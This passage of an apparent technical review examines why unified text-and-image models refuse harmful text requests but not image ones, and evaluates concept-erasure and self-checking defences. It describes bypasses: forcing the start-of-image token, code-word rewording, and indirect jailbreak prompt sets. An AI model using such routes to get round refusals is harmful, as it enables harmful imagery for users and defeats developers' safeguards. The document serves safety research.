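Peng and colleagues measured first-token probabilities in Tar-7B and BAGEL as well as in Qwen2.5-7B, using the same 630 unsafe text prompts. They report four quantities:

- the total probability of words that begin a refusal
- the probability of the single likeliest token
- the entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero when the model is certain of its next token and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates
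- the refusal margin, which is positive when refusal words are stronger candidates than the alternatives

The last column of the table adds the share of harmful text requests that each model explicitly refused in the main benchmark.

| Model | Refusal words | Likeliest token | Entropy | Refusal margin | Explicit refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.942 | 0.971 | 0.097 | +7.5 | 27.3% |
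| Tar-7B | 0.173 | 0.857 | 0.537 | −6.4 | 30.8% |
| BAGEL | 0.00002 | 0.287 | 2.880 | −11.9 | 16.2% |

The probability of a refusal word falls from 94% in the language model to 17% in Tar-7B and almost zero in BAGEL. This looks like strong evidence that the unified models have lost much of their tendency to refuse. The prompts contain no pictures, so a failure to understand images cannot explain the drop.

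However, the test is a poor guide to how often the models refuse. Tar-7B gives refusal words less than a fifth of the probability that Qwen2.5-7B does, yet it explicitly refused slightly more requests. BAGEL's probability of 0.00002 implies about 0.01 refusals in 630 replies, but it refused 16.2% of requests, or about 102. BAGEL may begin its refusals with words that the researchers did not count, or the test may have presented the prompts in a different format from the main benchmark. The test does show that the models now open their replies very differently, but the fall in safe replies is better evidence that they have become less safe.

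Peng and colleagues suggest that learning to generate varied output may conflict with the precision that a reliable refusal needs. In their account, training spreads probability across more tokens, so a refusal is no longer the most likely opening. That could be true of BAGEL, whose most likely first token gets only 29% of the probability. The explanation fits Tar-7B less well, because that model still puts 86% on its most likely first token, nearly as much as Qwen2.5-7B, but usually opens with something other than a refusal.

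They also noticed that Tar occasionally produces image tokens in text-only tasks. They take this as a hint that sharing one output process between text and images causes interference, though they don't offer it as a main explanation.

#### Whether drawing is to blame

Peng and colleagues say they have not isolated a cause. Developers who build a unified model change its architecture, training data and training objective at the same time. Peng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning made vision-language models, which take images as input but cannot generate them, lose their safety training. The damage might therefore come from further training in general, with no special role for image generation.

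One existing comparison seems misleading. It contrasts Janus-Pro, which gave safe text replies 63.5% of the time, with DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat, a vision-language model that did so 97.8% of the time, but only the latter has had safety training. DeepSeek-VL-7B-Base is a fairer comparison because it also lacks safety training and comes from the same base language model as Janus-Pro. It gave safe replies 64.8% of the time and refused 40.3% of the requests, compared with 39.8% for Janus-Pro. Going by these two models, the ability to generate images barely reduced the safety of text replies.

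#### Show-o and Show-o2

Lee and colleagues suggest instead that unified models differ in safety because they inherit those differences from their language models. Their example is Show-o, which started from Phi-1.5, and its successor Show-o2, which started from Qwen2.5. The table gives the share of harmful requests that produced harmful output.

| Task | Show-o | Show-o2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text request, text reply | 15.5% | 54.1% |
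| Request written inside a picture, text reply | 0% | 13.2% |
| Request split between text and picture, text reply | 5.3% | 39.9% |
| Text request, image | 60.6% | 65.8% |

Lee and colleagues suspect that Show-o2 became riskier partly because Qwen2.5 had the highest baseline risk in their evaluation. Their results support this only weakly. Qwen2.5-VL, the version of Qwen2.5 that reads images, gave harmful answers to 48.7% of the text requests. Four unified models did worse, including Janus-Pro, which is not derived from Qwen2.5. In Peng and colleagues' tests, which use blunter requests, Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfectly safe.

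A difference in ability seems more likely, because Show-o probably gave few useful answers of any kind. Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between harmful text output and scores on MMMU, a test of difficult questions about pictures. The correlation calculated from the four models they list is about 0.90, which is still high, but four models is a very small sample.

Comparing the two models therefore reveals little about whether refusals wear away, because both can draw and Show-o had few refusals to lose. The comparison is more informative about the image pathway. After the developers switched to a different language model, harmful text replies rose far more than harmful images. They changed other things as well, but this is roughly the result we would expect if the language model's willingness to answer has little influence on what the image pathway draws.

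#### Why weaker text refusals do not create the gap

Even if training a model to generate images weakens its refusals, this cannot explain why it refuses requests for text but not for images. The model already refuses no image requests, so refusing fewer text requests would only narrow the gap.

Lost refusals limit how much protection a developer would gain by letting the model decide whether to generate an image. Even if BAGEL had that choice, it might well accept most harmful image requests.

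### Recognising harm and drawing it anyway

Perhaps unified models know that their pictures are harmful and draw them regardless. Lee and colleagues tried to measure this with a self-awareness score. They show a model its own output and ask whether it is unsafe, then compare the answer with the verdict of an external judge. For $N$ outputs,

$$\text{SAS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left[R(y_j) = S(y_j)\right]$$

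where $R(y_j)$ is 1 if the external judge finds output $y_j$ unsafe, $S(y_j)$ is 1 if the model itself does, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the two agree and 0 when they don't. A score of 100% means that the model always agrees with the judge.

Lee and colleagues tested leading models and found that most had high risk ratings and scores of around 60%. They conclude that models sometimes recognise harmful requests but fail to block the output.

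A score of 60% is weak evidence for this, because a model can reach nearly that level without recognising anything. Suppose that the judge finds a share $h$ of the outputs unsafe and that the model calls a share $q$ unsafe at random. The expected agreement is

$$hq + (1-h)(1-q)$$

BAGEL's output is harmful about 54% of the time, averaged over the six tasks on which Lee and colleagues tested it. BAGEL would therefore be about 54% accurate at judging its own outputs if it labeled them all unsafe, and 50% accurate if it guessed at random. An accuracy near 60% would be only a little better.

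The score also mixes two kinds of error. A model can classify an output as safe when the judge classifies it as unsafe, or the reverse. Measuring how often a model generates images it can recognize as harmful would require $P(S=1 \mid R=1)$, the share of unsafe outputs that the model itself classifies as unsafe. Two models with the same self-awareness score could differ greatly on this measure.

GPT-5 makes the self-awareness score even harder to interpret. It had the lowest risk ratings of all the models but also a low self-awareness score, which Lee and colleagues describe as a trade-off between safe behaviour and the ability to judge safety. But only about 21% of its outputs were harmful on average across the seven tasks, so it could have scored about 79% by calling everything safe. If it scored 60%, it would have disagreed with the judge on 40% of its outputs. Missed harm could account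 for at most 21 points of that, so the remaining 19 points or more would be outputs that GPT-5 called unsafe and the judge passed.

GPT-5 may be stricter than the judge. It may also have labelled some of its own refusals unsafe because the requests behind them were harmful. Lee and colleagues leave room for this confusion, since their formula concerns outputs but they describe the score as a measure of how well a model recognises harmful prompts. Either way, a low score doesn't show that GPT-5 fails to detect harm, and its low risk rating doesn't show that it acts on the harm it detects, since filters around the model may account for much of that rating.

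The way models treat requests is better evidence that they recognize harm. Janus-Pro refuses many harmful text requests, and Leng and colleagues found that it softened toxic prompts when rephrasing them. When processing text, it must therefore detect at least some of the harm in prompts like those it will illustrate.

It is less clear that Janus-Pro can recognise harm in a picture. Peng and colleagues asked models questions that combined text with an image. Janus-Pro refused 20% of the questions when both parts were harmful, 18% when only the text was harmful, and 4.5% when only the image was. Harmful words seem to trigger its refusals, and a harmful picture adds little. Show-o2, by contrast, refused 35% of questions with only a harmful image and 24% with only harmful text. The questions came from different datasets, so their wording may explain some of these differences.

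Even a model that judges pictures well would normally do so too late to prevent unsafe ones. The self-awareness test shows the model a finished output, but the usual image mode has no step for judging safety before drawing starts. Janus-Pro also uses separate visual encoders for reading and drawing pictures, so the encoder that would inspect a finished picture plays no role in making it.

If the text side recognises harmful requests, having the model write a plan before it draws should help. *Unsafe by Reciprocity* (Wang and Huang, 2026) found that planning first lowered unsafe output from Janus-Pro on all nine of the paper's measures, but from BAGEL on only five.

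### Whether better text alignment would close the gap

These explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if developers improved refusals in text and changed nothing else.

If the inserted token is the main cause, raising a model's text refusal rate would widen the refusal gap. Suppose a developer raised Janus-Pro's text refusal rate from 40% to 80%. Image mode would still begin with the start-of-image token, so image refusals would stay at zero and the gap would double from 40 to 80 points. The harm gap would probably grow too, because text replies would become safer while the images stayed the same.

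The feet experiment also suggests that text training would not be enough. Refusals learned in text carried over to image requests when the model could choose how to reply, so text training can teach a model when not to start a picture. But the training did not remove the model's ability to draw the forbidden subject, and the refusals often failed when the wording changed. More training examples would cover more wordings, but developers cannot anticipate every code word.

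Text alignment could help more under the other two explanations. If teaching a model to draw weakens its refusals, developers could repeat the safety training afterwards. If a model already recognises harmful requests, better alignment could make its judgement more reliable. But either change would make the images safer only if the model could act on its judgement before drawing, which it cannot do while the software decides whether to draw.

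The evidence for the inserted token is the strongest of the four, because refusals disappeared when Aerni and colleagues changed how the reply began in models with the same weights. They also left out a system prompt and a short instruction in image mode, but these omissions probably didn't matter, since the model could not have refused in that mode anyway.

A company that runs a unified model on its own servers could have the model answer in words first and start a picture only if it accepts the request. This would not protect an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can insert the start-of-image token themselves. Developers would have to change what such a model draws after that token.

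## Safety training of the image pathway

As of October 2026, no published method appears to close the refusal gap in an open unified model. Researchers have mostly worked instead on changing what a model draws once image mode has started. At least four groups have published ways to remove unwanted content from models that draw with discrete tokens. Their edited models produce fewer harmful pictures, in some tests far fewer, but still draw something for every request.

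### Why methods for diffusion models do not carry over

Researchers developed most concept erasure methods for diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, and those methods rely on features that token-based models lack.

In Stable Diffusion, a separate text encoder processes the prompt and guides the image-generating network through cross-attention layers. Many erasure methods edit these layers. Han, Gong and colleagues (2025) point out in *VCE* that token-based models lack them. In Janus-Pro, the same transformer processes words and image tokens in one sequence. Fan and colleagues conclude that the weights worth editing are in the language backbone, where an edit can easily damage other abilities.

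Safety methods for diffusion models can also steer the entire picture at every step. In a token-based model, they can steer only one patch at a time, and most patches have nothing to do with the unwanted content. Han and colleagues adapted Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers a diffusion model away from unsafe content during generation, to LlamaGen, a token-based image generator. A detector still found 233 nude body parts in LlamaGen's pictures, down from 269.

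A third obstacle concerns the training signal. A well-known diffusion method, Erasing Stable Diffusion, trains a model towards the target

$$z_{\text{target}} = z_{\varnothing} - \eta\,(z_c - z_{\varnothing})$$

where $z_c$ is the original model's prediction when the prompt is the unwanted concept, $z_{\varnothing}$ is its prediction with an empty prompt, and $\eta$ sets the strength. This is the guidance formula from Janus-Pro's image mode with a negative multiplier, so it pushes the picture away from the prompt instead of towards it.

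In a diffusion model, the predictions with and without the prompt start from the same noisy picture, so any difference between them comes from the prompt. Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) explain in *OBLIVIATE* that this isn't true of token-based models, where each prediction depends on the patches already drawn. If the model draws one picture with the prompt and another without it, the two soon have little in common, and the difference between the predictions mostly reflects the mismatch between the pictures. When the researchers used this difference to make Liquid, a token-based unified model, forget the Coca-Cola logo, its pictures deteriorated well before the logo disappeared.

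Erasing a concept can also fail when the prompt uses a related word. When Fan and colleagues applied the diffusion method to randomly chosen patches in Janus-Pro, erasing "nudity" had no effect on prompts that contained "naked".

Some of these obstacles do not apply to Show-o2 and BAGEL, which generate images by diffusion or a closely related method. Existing erasure methods may suit them better, but none of the four groups tested either model.

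### The self-improving codebook

In June 2026, a group at Wuhan University and the University of Oxford published *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks*. Their method edits the codebook, the table of patch vectors from which the model builds every picture, so the edit also affects pictures the software forces the model to draw.

The first part of the method produces training data without human labels. The model generates images from prompts that all involve one kind of harm, such as nudity, and then judges whether each image is harmful. For each prompt whose image it flags, the model writes a safe version that replaces the unsafe words and changes as little else as possible, then generates an image from that version too.

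The researchers then look up the codebook vectors for both pictures in each pair. If a picture has $K$ tokens and each vector has $D$ numbers, the harmful picture in pair $i$ gives a table $H_i$ with $K$ rows and $D$ columns, and the safe one gives $S_i$. The average difference over $n$ pairs is

$$E = \frac{(H_1 - S_1) + (H_2 - S_2) + \cdots + (H_n - S_n)}{n}$$

Differences in background should mostly cancel out, leaving whatever the harmful pictures have in common.

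Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into its most important directions, gives

$$E = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in the space of patch vectors, and the values in $\Sigma$ rank them by how much of $E$ they account for. The researchers take the top $k$ directions, $V_k$, as the "harmful space". They remove it from the codebook $W$ with

$$P = V_k V_k^{\top}, \qquad W^{\text{proj}} = W(I - P)$$

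To treat two harms together, such as nudity and violence, they combine the top directions for both.

This removal also takes away useful visual detail. The last step therefore trains a correction $\Delta$ on safe prompts and pictures but only lets it act in directions where $E$ is close to zero. If $V_{\text{null}}$ holds those directions,

$$Q = V_{\text{null}}V_{\text{null}}^{\top}, \qquad W^{\text{safe}} = W^{\text{proj}} + \Delta Q$$

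The directions in $Q$ are at right angles to those in $P$, so the training cannot restore what the projection removed. The researchers then repeat the whole procedure with more pairs until the results stop improving.

#### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that each patch vector has two numbers, each picture has two patches, and there are two pairs of pictures. In the first pair, the harmful picture minus the safe one gives (4, 3) for the first patch and (1, 2) for the second. In the second pair, the differences are (2, 5) and (2, 2). The average is

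$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 1.5 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both rows point in the same direction, (0.6, 0.8), so the decomposition finds one harmful direction and nothing at right angles to it. The projection matrices are

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

Removing the component along (0.6, 0.8) changes a codebook entry of (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6). An entry of (4, −3) doesn't change because it has no component in that direction. An entry of (3, 4) lies entirely along that direction, so it becomes (0, 0) and the patch loses all its content.

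If the fine-tuning step would add (1, 0) to the first entry, multiplying by $Q$ changes that update to (0.64, −0.48), and the entry becomes (1.44, −1.08). The entry still has no component in the harmful direction.

Removing one of only two dimensions leaves every patch on a single line, which would ruin most pictures, so a real codebook needs many more dimensions than the method removes. The researchers found that removing eight directions ($k = 8$) gave the best balance between safety and quality. The default Janus configuration on Hugging Face has only eight numbers per codebook vector, and removing eight directions would leave nothing. The researchers must therefore have worked with longer vectors, perhaps the ones the transformer receives after a further layer has processed the codebook entries.

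#### Fewer unsafe pictures

The table shows the share of pictures generated by the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro that were unsafe, before and after the edit. A nudity detector scored the sexual category, and a general classifier of inappropriate images scored the others.

| Category | I2P | CoPro | ViSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 12% → 4% | 2.2% → 1.3% | 14% → 5% |
| Violence | 39% → 21% | 28% → 18% | 47% → 32% |
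| Hate | 38% → 19% | 19% → 14% | 32% → 16% |
| Self-harm | 40% → 23% | 26% → 19% | 37% → 22% |
| Illegal activity | 25% → 17% | 31% → 21% | 26% → 18% |
| Harassment | 31% → 15% | 28% → 20% | 30% → 22% |
| Shocking | 53% → 32% | 27% → 19% | 33% → 22% |

Sexual pictures fell by about two-thirds on I2P and ViSU. Unsafe pictures in the other categories fell by roughly a quarter to a half, so most of them usually remained.

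The method did better on four other sets of prompts meant to elicit nudity. The share of nude pictures fell from 14% to 2% on P4D, from 25% to 3% on MMA-Diffusion, from 20% to 5% on UnlearnDiffAtk and from 8% to 1% on UD. On MPUP, which pairs a text prompt with a visual one, pornography fell from 37% to 19%, physical harm from 41% to 27%, hate speech from 17% to 12% and fraud from 22% to 17%.

The researchers tested five kinds of model, with Janus-Pro in two sizes. LlamaGen only generates images, so it isn't a unified model. The averages below weight the seven I2P categories equally. Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower scores are better.

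| Model | Sexual | Average of seven categories | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1B | 12% → 4% | 34% → 19% | 68.8 → 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 9% → 5% | 30% → 17% | 67.9 → 68.3 |
| VILA-U | 11% → 3% | 32% → 17% | 69.7 → 69.9 |
| Emu3 | 13% → 5% | 33% → 19% | 66.4 → 68.1 |
| OmniMamba | 13% → 4% | 33% → 19% | 70.7 → 70.9 |
| LlamaGen | 14% → 6% | 33% → 19% | 71.2 → 72.5 |

Image quality fell only slightly for every model. The FID values come from only 1,000 images per model, which tends to inflate them, so they are not comparable with values from other papers.

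The projection alone lowered a standard score for how well pictures match harmless prompts from 30.5 to 26.1, and fine-tuning raised it back to 30.2. The edited model scored 0.62 on GenEval, compared with 0.64 for the original. When the researchers instead adapted a method that changes the transformer's weights, the share of sexual pictures on I2P fell only from 12.8% to 7.5%, and FID rose from 69 to 92.

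Repeating the "self-improving" procedure worked only slightly better than running one larger round. One round with 100 pairs cut the share of sexual pictures on I2P from 12.8% to 6.6%. The share fell to 4.6% after a second round and 4.1% after a third, then stopped improving. A single round with 300 pairs cut it to 4.7%. For violence, the share was 20.5% after three rounds and 23.5% after the single larger round. The plateau suggests that more pairs of the same kind would not remove the remaining violence.

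#### Are the categories what they seem?

This method nominally covers more kinds of harm than the other three, but one classifier scored every category except the sexual one, and it only detects whether a picture looks inappropriate in general. A lower score for illegal activity therefore means that the model made fewer disturbing pictures, but it may not have made fewer pictures of crimes.

Some of the prompts also have little to do with their labels. The researchers illustrate "hate" with a prompt for a scary face from a nightmare, and "illegal activity" with a portrait of a woman drinking an iced latte in an art student's apartment. A text model would have no reason to refuse either. MPUP is probably more informative about hate and fraud, and the improvement there was only about five percentage points. When the researchers used human labels instead of the model's own, the rate for hate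 speech fell a little further, to 10%, and the rate for fraud fell to 14%.

### Fine-tuning the transformer

EAR, VCE and Obliviate leave the codebook alone and retrain the network that chooses the image tokens.

#### EAR

To replace unwanted content with a substitute, Fan and colleagues match the internal values that Janus-Pro computes for the two prompts. They found that correcting one patch at a time wrecked the pictures, so they add up the error over a window $W$ of consecutive patches:

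$$\mathcal{L}_W = \sum_{t \in W} \left\| h_t^{\text{new}} - h_t^{\text{substitute}} \right\|^2$$

The method excludes any window whose total is below a threshold, since its patches probably show nothing related to the concept. Training takes 50 steps and changes only the first five layers of the transformer.

Fan and colleagues tested EAR on 1,539 prompts that use metaphor and indirect language to obtain nudity. The share that produced nude pictures fell from 57.7% to 24.8%. FID, which measures distance from real pictures, nearly doubled, from 25.4 to 50.4, though they describe the loss of quality as moderate. EAR was better at erasing churches or the style of Van Gogh, with success rates of around 90% and much less damage to image quality.

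Some of the pictures were probably safe only by accident. For many of these prompts, Janus-Pro drew almost the same thing, a blue sky above a dark silhouette, before and after the training. Fan and colleagues think the model draws this picture by default when it fails to interpret the prompt.

#### VCE

Han and colleagues use preference training. They have a model draw pictures of the unwanted concept, and a second AI model describes each picture and leaves the unsafe parts out of the description. The first model then draws a new picture from the cleaned description. This produces pairs of pictures that ideally differ only in the unsafe content, and training shifts probability from the unsafe picture $y^-$ to the safe one $y^+$:

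$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The researchers divide by the number of image tokens, $|y|$, to keep training stable, because the standard version collapsed. They also delete random words from the prompt $x$ during training so that the model learns from the visual contrast instead of particular words.

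VCE cut the number of nude body parts in LlamaGen's pictures from 269 to 46 on I2P prompts. An existing method reached 47 but left many more exposed breasts. On FLUX.1, a diffusion model, VCE reduced the count from 605 to 190. In a separate test on ordinary objects, the side effects depended on which object the researchers erased. After they erased cars, a classifier still recognised 97% of the other objects that LlamaGen drew, but after they erased horses it recognised only 62%.

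VCE says little directly about the refusal gap because LlamaGen does not generate text, and so has no text refusals that could fail to carry over to image generation.

#### Obliviate

Shakibania and colleagues solve the problem of mismatched pictures by using only one. A frozen copy of the model draws a picture of the unwanted concept. For each patch, the researchers then compute the frozen copy's prediction twice, with and without the prompt, and keep the preceding patches the same both times. The erasure formula turns the two predictions into a target distribution $p_{\text{target}}^{(k)}$ for patch $k$. A second copy learns to match these distributions across all $N$ patches:

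$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_{\text{target}}^{(k)} \,\|\, p_{\theta}^{(k)}\right)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Matching the whole distribution, not just the single best token, matters because many different tokens can produce much the same patch. When the researchers trained Liquid on single tokens instead, erasure was only slightly worse overall, but FID was 23.2 instead of 15.4.

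They also retested EAR on Janus-Pro, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows the share of images in which a detector found the unwanted content.

| Test on Janus-Pro | Original | EAR | Obliviate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, T2I-RiskyPrompt | 62.1% | 28.3% | 18.1% |
| Nudity, I2P | 14.4% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 55.8% | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| Nudity, MMA-Diffusion | 18.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
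| FID after erasing nudity | 12.4 | 31.6 | 12.3 |
| Gore, T2I-RiskyPrompt | 94.7% | 88.1% | 77.8% |
| Coca-Cola branding | 87.8% | 85.6% | 0.2% |

Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion consist of indirect or machine-optimised prompts designed to get around safety measures. Obliviate defends against these prompts very well and barely changes image quality in Janus-Pro. Image quality fell somewhat more in the other two models, with FID rising from 14.2 to 15.4 in Liquid and from 12.1 to 15.3 in Emu3-Gen, the image-generating version of Emu3.

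The training was less effective against gore. Janus-Pro still produced it for more than three-quarters of the prompts after training, while the rate fell from 86.9% to 56.8% in Emu3-Gen and from 87.7% to 39.1% in Liquid. The codebook method seems to do better on violence, but the I2P prompts used to test it produced unsafe images only 39% of the time even before the edit. The gore prompts in T2I-RiskyPrompt nearly always elicit gore from the original models, so they are a harder test, and their results are probably closer to what an explicit request would produce.

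Obliviate's effectiveness also depends on how the researchers describe the concept they want to erase. For nudity in Emu3-Gen, the average detection rate was 4.8% after erasure with a detailed description and 27.8% with a simple one. For the Coca-Cola logo, the simple description worked better, leaving a rate of 4.1% compared with 91.2% for the detailed one. Combining several erasures weakens them. In a test on ordinary objects in Janus-Pro, the detection rate was zero after one or two erasures but 48% after five. Covering all the harms in a safety benchmark would require many more than five.

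### Removal instead of refusal

All four methods remove content. None of them teaches a model to decline a request.

| Method | Models | Prompts in the safety tests | Harms tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook edit | Janus-Pro, VILA-U, Emu3, OmniMamba, LlamaGen | Users' prompts, openly harmful prompts and attacks | Seven categories, plus fraud |
| EAR | Janus-Pro | Indirect prompts for nudity | Nudity |
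| VCE | LlamaGen, FLUX.1 | Users' prompts, many only implicitly sexual | Nudity |
| Obliviate | Liquid, Emu3-Gen, Janus-Pro | Users' prompts, human-checked risky prompts and attacks | Nudity and gore |

The codebook researchers say they aim to stop innocent prompts, such as "A painting of a gorgeous woman", from producing nude images. Content removal is the right approach for such a prompt. Refusal would be a mistake because the user asked for something acceptable.

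Removal works less well for other harms. A forged identity card has the same visual elements as a genuine one in a stock photo, so a model that could no longer draw the first would struggle to draw the second. The harm comes from how the user intends to use the picture. A model can refuse on the basis of that intent, at least when the request reveals it, whereas a change to the codebook affects every request regardless of intent.

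None of the four groups appears to have measured text refusals after the edit. In Janus-Pro, the codebook edit should not affect them, because a text reply to a text request uses no codebook vectors. EAR and Obliviate are riskier because they retrain the transformer that also generates the refusals, and further training has weakened refusals in other unified models. After erasing objects from Janus-Pro, Shakibania and colleagues found almost no change in its ability to answer questions about pictures, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show whether the model still refuses.

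Nobody seems to have rerun UniSAFE or Uni-SafeBench on an edited model either, but the scoring rules indicate roughly what would happen. Peng and colleagues tell their judge to rate a picture as safe if it lacks the unsafe element the user requested. Janus-Pro could therefore score as much safer on Uni-SafeBench while its refusal gap stayed at 40 points. Lee and colleagues expect a properly safeguarded model to refuse harmful image requests. On their severity scale, perfect erasure would score 1 and constant refusal 0, but both would have an ASR of zero.

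The harm gap could close without the model refusing any requests. The codebook edit reduced unsafe I2P pictures from the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro by about 43%. If it did the same on UniSAFE, the model's image ASR would fall from 64% to about 36%, below its text ASR of 50%, and the harm gap would go from +14 points to −14. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the methods achieved little on gore and fraud. Even if it held, more than a third of harmful requests would still produce a harmful picture.

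### Trained refusal in image mode

The closest thing to a trained refusal is the feet experiment, in which the refusals disappeared once the software forced Janus-Pro to draw.

No one appears to have published a way to train a unified model to refuse after image mode has begun. The image head of a token-based model can't produce words, so the refusal would have to be a picture, such as a blank panel, or a new token that stops image generation. EAR already trains a model to replace one kind of picture with another, and a developer could presumably use a blank panel as the replacement. Training the model to do this for harmful requests in general, rather than for one concept at a time, would be harder.

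Recent work on steering vectors hints at another route. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, took pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and averaged the difference in a model's internal values. The result is a vector $\hat{v}$ that they add to the internal values $h$ while the model generates:

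$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat{v}$$

A vector that makes a unified model write more cheerfully also makes it draw more cheerful pictures. In tests of eight concepts in three such models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, adding a text-derived vector at a suitable depth recovered more than 80% of the effect of an image-derived vector for every concept except left and right.

So text and image generation share more inside these models than the refusal gap might suggest. But none of the eight concepts was a refusal or a kind of harm, and it is unclear how a refusal vector would affect an image. A vector for formal language produced formal clothing and rooms, so a vector for refusal might produce closed doors or people shaking their heads. A vector for the difference between violent and peaceful scenes seems more useful, though it would again remove content rather than make the model refuse. Zeng and colleagues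 also cite work by Gao and colleagues in which facts edited on the text side mostly failed to appear in generated images.

### Checking by the text side

A unified model can read pictures as well as draw them, so it could check its own output and withhold anything harmful. The codebook researchers use this ability to label their training data, and they tested it on 500 pictures in each of four categories. The model agreed with human judgements on 83% of pictures for sexual content, 91% for violence, 89% for self-harm and 78% for shocking content. The specialised detectors in the same comparison did worse, agreeing with people on 68% to 83%.

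They also report recall, the share of harmful pictures that the model recognised as harmful, which Lee and colleagues' self-awareness score does not measure. Recall ranged from 81% to 90%. This is much better evidence than the self-awareness score that a unified model can recognise harm in its own pictures.

If the model is this good at spotting unsafe pictures, withholding them might be simpler than editing the codebook. The last column below gives a rough estimate for Janus-Pro 1B on I2P, calculated by multiplying the original share of unsafe pictures by the share the model would miss.

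| Category | Original | After the codebook edit | If the model withheld what it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 12% | 4% | about 1% |
| Violence | 39% | 21% | about 6% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 23% | about 4% |
| Shocking | 53% | 32% | about 10% |

By this estimate, the check would let through far fewer unsafe pictures than the edit the researchers derived from it. The estimate mixes two datasets and two definitions of harm, so the numbers may be far off, but the difference is large.

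False alarms would be the main drawback. For sexual content, the model correctly classified 88% of the unsafe pictures and 83% of all pictures, so its accuracy on the safe ones must have been below 83%. It would therefore have withheld more than one in six safe pictures. For shocking content, it would have withheld more than one in five. These pictures all came from prompts in a safety dataset, and false alarms may be rarer for ordinary requests.

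The wording of the check also matters, especially when a picture isn't obviously shocking. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tests whether image generators will produce functionally harmful artifacts, meaning things in an ordinary-looking picture that someone could misuse. Qwen3-VL-8B, which Peng and colleagues use as their judge, caught 49.8% of these pictures when given a general safety policy and 80.4% when the instructions broke the question into separate conditions. Several detectors built for image safety did much worse, and one caught only 1.6%. Qwen3-VL is a separate model that does not generate images, so a unified model checking its own output might not do as well.

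Training could improve such checks. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a unified model that examines each picture it draws, writes down what is wrong with it, and either draws a new version or stops. The training rewards each written comment for how much it improves the next picture. The method targets visual flaws, but a reward for removing harmful content could work similarly. No one seems to have published a test of this.

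The text side could also check the prompt before the model generates an image, which would save compute when a request is rejected. Making the model plan in words first is a weak version of this, and it helped Janus-Pro more consistently than BAGEL. Asking the model directly whether a request is harmful might work better, since it would not have to refuse on its own initiative.

Either check would in effect let the model refuse in image mode, but anyone who downloads the weights could remove it, as they could a filter. An edit to the weights or the codebook is harder to avoid, but only if developers make it before releasing the model. The original versions of Janus-Pro, Emu3 and the others are already public, so people can keep using those.

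## Commercial systems and the filters around them

A company that runs a model on its own servers can block harmful image requests even if the model would accept them. UniSAFE covers two commercial systems, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Both stopped some harmful image requests but, on the benchmark's average scores, still produced harmful output more often in images than in text.

### Harm in text and in pictures

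The table shows how often plain text requests led to harmful output, according to Lee and colleagues. The last column also includes the verdicts of a third judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

| Output | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5 Nano as judge | Average of all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, images | 27.3% | 28.5% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5, text | 2.1% | 12.3% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, harm gap (points) | +25.2 | +16.2 | +20.2 |
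| Gemini 2.5, images | 45.4% | 48.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5, text | 22.6% | 52.3% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5, harm gap (points) | +22.8 | −3.4 | +7.6 |

GPT-5's pictures were harmful about four times as often as its text replies. The gap varied by judge but was at least 16 points for all three. Lee and colleagues write in their discussion that GPT-5's rate of harmful replies on text tasks is below 5%, but their results for its three text tasks range from 5.5% to 12.7%.

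Gemini's gap is much less certain because the text replies came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and the images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The two models could differ in safety for reasons unrelated to the type of output.

Whether Gemini has a gap also depends on the judge. GPT-5 Nano rates Gemini's text as slightly more harmful than its pictures. But GPT-5 Nano also rates text as harmful more often in general. It labeled 70% of BAGEL's text replies harmful, while Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 43% harmful. The different results for Gemini therefore don't seem to come from Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias toward its own answers.

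Human annotators rated a sample of the same outputs on the benchmark's severity scale, from 0 to 3. GPT-5 averaged 0.92 for pictures and 0.63 for text, while Gemini averaged 1.42 for pictures and 1.69 for text. The annotators thus agreed that GPT-5 does worse in pictures, but they rated Gemini's text as riskier than its pictures.

Differences between the two sets of requests could also create a gap. Lee and colleagues average over seven categories of harm for images and nine for text. Six categories are in both lists. The image list adds violations of legal rights, and the text list adds cybersecurity, privacy and economic harm.

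A worst-case calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that GPT-5 produced a harmful picture for every legal-rights request and never wrote anything harmful in the three text-only categories. Its rates over the six shared categories would then be

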